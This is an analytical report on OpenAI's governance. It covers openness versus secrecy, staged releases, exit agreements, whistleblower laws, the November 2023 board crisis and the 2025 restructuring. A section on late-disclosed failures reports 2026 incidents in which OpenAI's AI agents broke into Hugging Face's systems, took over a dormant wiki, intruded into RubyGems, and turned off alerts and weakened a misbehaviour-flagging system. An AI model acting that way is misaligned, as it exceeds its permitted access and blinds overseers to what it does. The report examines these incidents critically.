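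Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) sets out the case against openness in more detail. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up close to the front. With rivals this close, a leader that delays its system to make it safe may lose its lead to a less careful team, for example if it spends six months building a control mechanism after the rest of the system works. It would also risk its lead by choosing a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more teams near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

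The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the same result. Its safety level is s = μ/(ne), where μ is the spread of ability, n is the number of serious teams and e is the enmity between them. Sharing algorithms lowers μ and raises n. With e at 1, going from two teams and μ = 2 to four teams and μ = 1 cuts safety from 1 to 0.25. But Bostrom points out that competitors who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to put speed before safety, which in the model lowers e and so raises safety.

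His conclusions depend on what a laboratory shares:

- Openness about safety techniques and risks seems to him "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't give away too much else.
- He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, because it builds trust and favours projects whose aims many people can accept.
- Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It lets society prepare and shows governments when to step in, but it may also intensify the race.
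- Openness about science and code costs little while advanced AI is far off and becomes dangerous near the end.

A laboratory could therefore start open and close later, as Sutskever proposed. Bostrom objects that a reversible policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI, and the hope of sharing them was a main reason to want openness.

Those who favour openness reply that secrecy prevents outside checking. Bostrom himself makes this argument best. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders, who did not build the system and don't profit from it, can correct them. A second reply, from Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016), is that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.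 Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he expects freely available algorithms to make computing power more decisive, which could favour those who are already rich and powerful.

The two replies require different remedies. A laboratory can let outsiders test a model without publishing it, and can tell them about its plans without sharing code. But testing doesn't address concentrated power, because the laboratory still decides who can use the model and on what terms. And if rivals rediscover a secret method within months, the laboratory has given up outside scrutiny for a very short lead.

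### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested the argument in practice with GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper on how the model worked but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Under an approach it called staged release, it released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between stages it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers who studied the risks. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics had dismissed the staged release as publicity, and two recent graduates of Brown University had already built their own version in August with about $50,000 worth of computing. Safety still explains the decision best, because OpenAI had no language product to protect, described its method from the start, and gave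 the full model away when the harm it feared did not appear.

OpenAI still published its method for GPT-3 in 2020, including the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the mixture of text used in training. But it kept the weights and sold access through an online service, which returns the model's output without giving customers a copy. OpenAI said that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off abusers, which a developer can't do once people have downloaded a model. That September it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. Other customers could still use the service, but only Microsoft had access to the underlying model. Concern about misuse could justify the online service, but Microsoft's money, not that concern, explains the exclusive licence.

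The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, its hardware, the amount of computing and the training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*. Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so freely, even though he had planned in 2016 to stop doing so. The Verge mentioned legal liability as another possible motive, since details of the training data could help copyright holders sue.

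Competition was a new reason for secrecy, since the Charter had mentioned only safety and security. OpenAI cited it again in September 2024, when it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full written reasoning of its o1 model from users. The test for mission drift is whether the public got something comparably strong in return for the lost publications. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that outside testers had worked with versions of GPT-4o for several months before release, and that government institutes and independent groups test its models. It later added a web page of continuing safety results, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Bostrom recommends this kind of openness about safety. But it is a weaker replacement, because OpenAI decides who gets access and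 what to report, while anyone could check a published method or model.

ETO's *OpenAI*, a profile by a Georgetown University data project, lists 166 AI research articles between 2015 and 2025, which is few for such an influential company. The count adds little, though, because it doesn't show how much important information each article revealed.

In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course and published the weights, though not the training data, of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Competition probably prompted the release, though the safety test made it defensible. In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model with open weights,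 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. The August models were of a kind that rivals were already giving away, and two days after releasing them OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 with closed weights.

GPT-6 Astra is a better example of restriction for safety. In December 2025 OpenAI had warned that coming models might find unknown security holes, and it planned to give users different levels of access, according to OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). When Astra reached the highest cyber risk level in OpenAI's safety framework in September 2026, the company limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. The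 restriction covers one dangerous ability and follows a threshold that OpenAI had set beforehand, and OpenAI loses sales by imposing it. Krakovna's worry about power remains, because OpenAI still chooses who may use those abilities.

### Unreleased models and closed teams

Outsiders need to know what a laboratory is about to build to prepare for it or object to it. OpenAI says little about what it is building until it is ready to launch. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2023 OpenAI told its own staff about Q*, a project some of them thought might be a breakthrough, only after Reuters had asked about it. In 2026 the public learned of a "highly capable, internal-only research model", comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI named it as the main cause of a security incident.

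Commercial advantage is the most likely explanation for OpenAI's secrecy about what its models can do before they launch. If it were dangerous for people to know about an ability, it would still be dangerous after launch, when OpenAI advertises that ability widely. Secrecy might help safety in one way, since news of a rival's progress might make other laboratories hurry, but OpenAI could still tell a regulator in confidence. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that has been in force since January 2026, requires something close to this. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

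Secrecy between teams is harder to judge. Karen Hao described OpenAI as guarded in MIT Technology Review in 2020, and the company's controls later became formal. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", which limits each sensitive project to a list of approved people. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague was on the list before discussing the model in shared offices. OpenAI tightened its security further after DeepSeek's release, because it believed DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI's models.

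OpenAI has both safety and commercial reasons to protect its model weights, because a thief could use the model without OpenAI's safeguards and without paying for it. However, Bostrom's point about self-deception also applies inside a company, because a safety researcher who is not on the list cannot question the people who are. Confidentiality rules can also affect people who raise safety concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, says that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for sharing a safety document with outside researchers, after he had annoyed managers by sending board members a memo about poor security. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Each side has an interest in its own version, and neither version establishes which rule he broke or whether managers would have enforced it against someone else.

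### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They also could not disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. For many this was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and had left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's wealth.

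A second report by Piper described the terms in more detail. Under a standard letter, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which staff turn their units into cash. Because the units could not be traded on a stock exchange, exclusion could make them nearly worthless even if OpenAI cancelled none of them.

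Altman wrote after the first report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then found his signature, dated April 2023, on company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel or block equity. Chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, so Altman may have told the truth. But Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, and the head of human resources had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Kwon said that his team had noticed the problem about a month before the story appeared and that the delay was his fault. OpenAI did not withdraw the threat to cancel equity until a reporter had the papers.

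OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause was mutual. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI's concern for its reputation explains these agreements far better than safety or trade secrets do. A separate duty of confidentiality already protected its methods. A non-disparagement clause also bans critical opinions and criticism based on public facts. It most restricted the people outsiders most needed to hear from. The state attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose only if they know what happens inside the company, and former safety staff are among the few who can tell them.

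### The right to warn and the laws that followed

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks they worried about were legal. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let employees go public if those channels failed. The signatories accepted that trade secrets deserved protection.

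Anthropic had also used such clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, admitted this in July 2024 on the forum LessWrong, where another user had complained about the agreements. The company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity, which makes them much milder than OpenAI's. He also conceded that their routine use "conflicts with our mission" and that some had been unclear about whether people could reveal them. Anthropic had begun to remove the terms in June, and it promised not to enforce old ones against anyone with safety concerns. It also acted only after the scandal at OpenAI, which suggests that companies copy these clauses from standard employment documents without considering how they affect a mission. That may excuse the clauses, but it hardly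 excuses OpenAI's threat to equity.

Federal securities rules already barred companies from obstructing employees who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had done this. Those rules cover offences against investors, while SB 53 also covers dangers from AI. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company, and from punishing those who do. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses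 it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on older, general laws. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 also does not protect people who go to the press, which the letter's signers had wanted as a last resort. The European Union's general whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, can protect public disclosure if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

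### Failures that came out late

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide how quickly to admit that its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had misbehaved. It did so quickly in the most serious case. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It had said so publicly by 22 July, the date of a Guardian article cited in the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard. It published the technical report on 26 August.

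OpenAI handled a lesser case differently. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports Reuters' finding that company officials knew for weeks before the public did. Outside researchers published the story on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports OpenAI's explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. NDTV adds that OpenAI admitted some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them.

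A company has good reason not to announce a security hole before its victim has closed it, because doing so invites more attacks. That can explain a delay of a few days or weeks in a case like Hugging Face's, but not silence about an abandoned wiki. Competitors would not have gained much from learning about the wiki either. Concern for reputation is a more likely explanation, especially since executives were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face at the time, though disorganisation is also possible because the company had no rule about what to report. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late.

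On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for reporting cases in which a model does something its developers or users did not want, together with six new reports. An incident need not have caused harm to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed limit. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay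 the details.

The procedure is much better than none. The earliest of the six incidents dated from October 2025, so the public waited about eleven months to hear of it. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) covers a further report that OpenAI published on 20 October, so the disclosures continued after the first batch. But the targets apply only once someone has flagged a case, and OpenAI's own staff decide which track it belongs on. Employees who think their colleagues have wrongly held back a case can appeal to senior leadership, who have the most reason to worry about bad publicity.

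Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events, and that lawmakers should expand them. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that defaces a forgotten website falls well short of that. The whistleblower section also probably wouldn't protect an employee who disagrees with keeping such a case quiet, because the danger isn't great enough.

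## The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats. The case is the most direct test of whether a charity's board can overrule the head of the laboratory it controls. The directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss him, but they lost because OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could together take away most of what made the company worth controlling.

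### The directors and their powers

In its statement on the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit's board the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The board could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and because the directors were the nonprofit's only members, neither investors nor staff could vote them out. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, testified at the 2026 trial that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who does not advance the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

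The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, had left the board earlier in 2023.

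Those departures gave Altman's critics on the board a chance to remove him. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of sworn testimony from October 2025 that a forum user later posted, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Even then, all four critics had to agree, because the board would have split three to three if one of them had sided with Altman and Brockman. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), all four signed a document on 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

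### Five days

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to keep his job, and he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more departures, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning. O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft said that day it remained committed to Murati and her team.

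By Saturday Microsoft was preparing a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff. The American Bazaar reports Nadella's testimony that the company had done the legal work within 24 hours. That weekend the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft might have blocked a merger anyway, if it still had the right of approval described in OpenAI's 2019 memo.

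On Sunday the directors and Altman negotiated over his return but could not agree on a new board. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to put together. Murati had by then tried to rehire Altman herself. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and said that dismissing Altman was the "only path" to defending the mission.

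Microsoft announced on Monday that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. In a letter to the board, OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. Murati was the first to sign it, and Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

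On Tuesday 21 November the directors gave in. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman got his job back at once but did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### Why legal control was not enough

After Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors still had three of the four votes, because Altman and Brockman were off the board. They could lawfully have refused to reinstate Altman.

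Toner seems to have been willing to let OpenAI fail. According to Sutskever's deposition, executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with it. A director of an ordinary company could hardly say this, but a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, which may sometimes require them to let a subsidiary fail.

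OpenAI's collapse would not have ended its work. By 2023 Microsoft had access to OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence to use and sell its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026). Microsoft also owned the supercomputers. If the researchers moved to Microsoft, they could continue much of the same work for a corporation with no duty to humanity. If the directors had held out, they would have kept control of a nearly empty company and lost any influence over the technology.

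The staff's threat to quit was the pressure on the board most likely to succeed on its own. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed the letter, and a laboratory that loses nearly all its researchers is worth little. Still, the directors might have resisted for longer if the staff had had nowhere to go together, because a board worried about one company's recklessness might have preferred its staff scattered among several rivals. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She also asked Nadella for a public show of support, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon".

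Microsoft's offer to hire everyone solved this problem for the staff, because each employee could threaten to leave knowing that colleagues, computers and the technology would be available at Microsoft. The offer would have had little effect if employees had been content to work for Murati or Shear. Nadella was also protecting Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. He testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

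In principle, Microsoft could also have forced the board to give in by cutting off OpenAI's computing power. No testimony reported from the trial shows that it threatened to, and doing so would have damaged its own products and probably led to a lawsuit. Its control of that computing power therefore mattered mostly because it made the hiring offer believable. Nadella said in an interview about the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He told the jury he had meant the technology. Zilis, who had sat on OpenAI's board until that year, took it to mean complete control and called it "terrifying".

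The board's independent directors owned no shares, so the pending sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, put pressure on them only indirectly, by giving employees a reason to sign the letter.

The directors made all this worse by refusing to explain themselves. Silence alone would not have brought Altman back, but it lost them support they needed. Nadella could not get a clear answer about what Altman had done, and guessed that there had been "jealousies". Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she told the directors she did not want the interim post unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realize that her own choice would determine the outcome.

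Sutskever sent his evidence to the independent directors by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy let the directors surprise Altman, but it also meant that on Friday nobody outside the group had a reason to take their side. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

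### The competing accounts of the cause

The board was not under oath when it publicly accused Altman of not being candid. Toner gave details in a podcast in 2024 and then under oath in a deposition that the jury watched in 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her explanation that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. She learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Zilis's testimony that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about hearing nothing beforehand. Zilis worked for Musk, which is a reason for caution, but her account agrees on this point with that of Toner, who did not work for him.

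Murati made the most specific sworn accusation. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she then made sure the model went through the board. Musk's lawyer made the more serious claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's testimony supports the accusation that Altman made a false statement. If she and the lawyer were describing the same episode, as Sutskever's memo suggests, her testimony also contradicts the claim that OpenAI skipped the review.

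When Altman testified under oath, Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was "completely trustworthy" and pressed him about the directors' accusations, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Altman disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien report.

Sutskever's 52-page memo, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after she spoke with the executive Brad Lightcap, but he never checked with Lightcap. He also didn't ask Kwon about the safety review. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did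 not withdraw his accusations.

Some complaints about Altman do not depend on the memo. Murati listed her own complaints in a document dated September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Amodei is now a competitor of OpenAI, but he did not get his impressions of Altman from Murati's screenshots.

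The directors' hurry could also have a less flattering explanation. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He testified that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that at one point he supported removing her. Toner therefore had a personal reason to act while she still had a vote, though this does not make the directors' complaints false.

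After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the report. According to OpenAI, the firm found that trust had broken down and that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America took this to mean that the removal "wasn't warranted", which is a stronger claim than that it wasn't required.

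WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side. Sutskever agrees that the process was "rushed" and blames the board's inexperience. The accounts of why the board removed Altman are harder to reconcile. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the old board's concerns were not about product safety or security. But Sutskever had accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI. Murati's account suggests how both could be partly right, since a false statement about a safety review damages trust even if the model turns out to be safe.

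Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But without the report, outsiders cannot see whether the lawyers examined Murati's accusation or what they concluded. The trial did not settle the matter either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The sworn evidence is enough to explain why four directors stopped trusting Altman, but it gives much less support to the idea that they stopped him from doing something dangerous.

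### Loyalty or equity

OpenAI's staff could usually sell their units only when the company arranged a sale, and Altman's dismissal put a very large sale at risk. The people the three independent directors needed to keep therefore had a great deal of money at stake, although the directors themselves had none.

At the 2026 trial, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, confirmed that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, *Musk OpenAI lawsuit*, 2026), and Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). These figures overstate what employees stood to lose in November 2023, because by the time of the trial investors valued OpenAI at about ten times its valuation in the 2023 sale.

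The employees wrote that the board had "undermined our mission and company". OpenAI had recruited people who believed in building AGI, and they may well have thought that Altman's team was the best one to do it. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity and that he changed sides to save the company from destruction. The employees' threat to move to Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, is hard to reconcile with devotion to a charitable mission, though less so if they thought the mission was mainly to build AGI with the colleagues they had.

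Altman's part in the revolt is disputed. McCauley testified that she had heard second-hand reports of him and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman says he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #16* that the New Yorker's investigation differs from Altman's account.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of why employees signed. Signing carried little risk, because nobody had to resign unless the board refused, and the risk fell as more colleagues signed. Some people probably signed to avoid looking disloyal.

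OpenAI's records could separate the explanations better. If equity drove the revolt, employees with large holdings to sell should have signed earlier and at a higher rate than recent hires on the same teams who had nothing to sell. If both groups signed at the same rate, loyalty, belief in the mission or pressure from colleagues would explain more of the revolt. The terms of Microsoft's offer also matter. If Microsoft had guaranteed to replace lost equity, employees who cared only about money would have had less reason to demand Altman's return, because they could have moved there. Private messages from that weekend might show how often people mentioned the sale.

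Without such evidence, it seems most likely that money and loyalty both gave most employees reason to back Altman. Either motive gave the staff a veto, but the remedies differ. If money was decisive, a laboratory could weaken the veto by paying people in something other than its own shares, as Altman suggested in 2015. Changing how people are paid would do little if they acted mainly out of loyalty, and directors would have to earn the staff's trust long before they needed it.

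### The new board and the safety researchers who left

The new board gave Microsoft a seat as a non-voting observer. The jury saw texts in which Altman discussed new directors with Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, even though the board was supposed to supervise Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

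Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it the promised 20%.

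OpenAI had set no yearly schedule, so it could have argued that it still had three years to deliver. It could no longer argue this after May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. (The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony places the end of the team late in 2024, but Piedmont Exedra has it shortly after Sutskever left.) Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have provided less than it seemed to, because a fifth of the computing power of mid-2023 was a shrinking share of a fast-growing total. Dropping the promise still counts as mission drift, because it was a specific, dated, written commitment and OpenAI did not reserve a comparable amount of computing power for the same work at the time.

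The researchers left for different reasons. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever called the team's work "the most important work for the long term", but he testified that he left because he had a new research idea that suited a new company. Campbell left after managers told her late in 2024 that they were dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to prepare for them. Team members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue the work.

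These departures had far less effect than the letter of November 2023, because the safety researchers left a few at a time and OpenAI could carry on with its products without them. The employees who signed the letter had threatened to leave together, and OpenAI could not have built or sold its models if they had.

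## OpenAI's restructuring and the attempts to enforce its mission

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees stopped the charity's board from removing the chief executive. A year later investors wanted the charity to give up control of the company. OpenAI proposed this, backed down after two state attorneys general pressed it, and in October 2025 adopted a structure that gives the charity a very large stake but narrower powers. Musk and the state of California have taken OpenAI to court, but no court has decided whether the company has kept its promise to benefit humanity.

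### The price of keeping control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company, in which investors could own shares without a cap on profits. If the board had kept the old structure, OpenAI might have had to repay money it was already spending. In March 2025 OpenAI announced another $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) reports that SoftBank could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

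In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have satisfied the investors. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would have lost most of their influence, because the nonprofit would no longer have controlled anything important.

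Several groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The Markup (2025) reports that Meta, a competitor, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 12 December. Meta argued that the plan would encourage start-ups to use a charity's tax status until they began to make money. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been writing to both attorneys general since Altman's dismissal. In April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups sent Bonta a petition. That month a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) that OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building AGI. If that is right, OpenAI's need for money to build AGI does not by itself justify giving up the charity's control.

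In May 2025 OpenAI reversed the main part of the plan. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after consulting civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings. Each account favors its own author, but the two officials, unlike the plan's critics, had the power to block it.

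The investors accepted the compromise, and SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, even though the nonprofit still controlled the company. Investors apparently needed ordinary shares and no profit caps, but were willing to let a charity appoint the directors. OpenAI had offered to give up more of the charity's power than they required.

### What the charity gained and lost

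OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Employees and other investors hold the rest.

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. It can also remove them, but it is not the only one that can. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the original stakes, and if all shares are voted, the other stockholders would need about 90% of their own shares to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, and they could not succeed without Microsoft.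 If the Foundation sold shares to pay for grants, its position would weaken. At a stake of 10%, the others would need only about 74% of theirs.

The power to appoint directors also protects the company's managers from a takeover. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a bid by Musk. If most of the Foundation's directors put the company first, Class N shares will mainly protect those directors from other shareholders.

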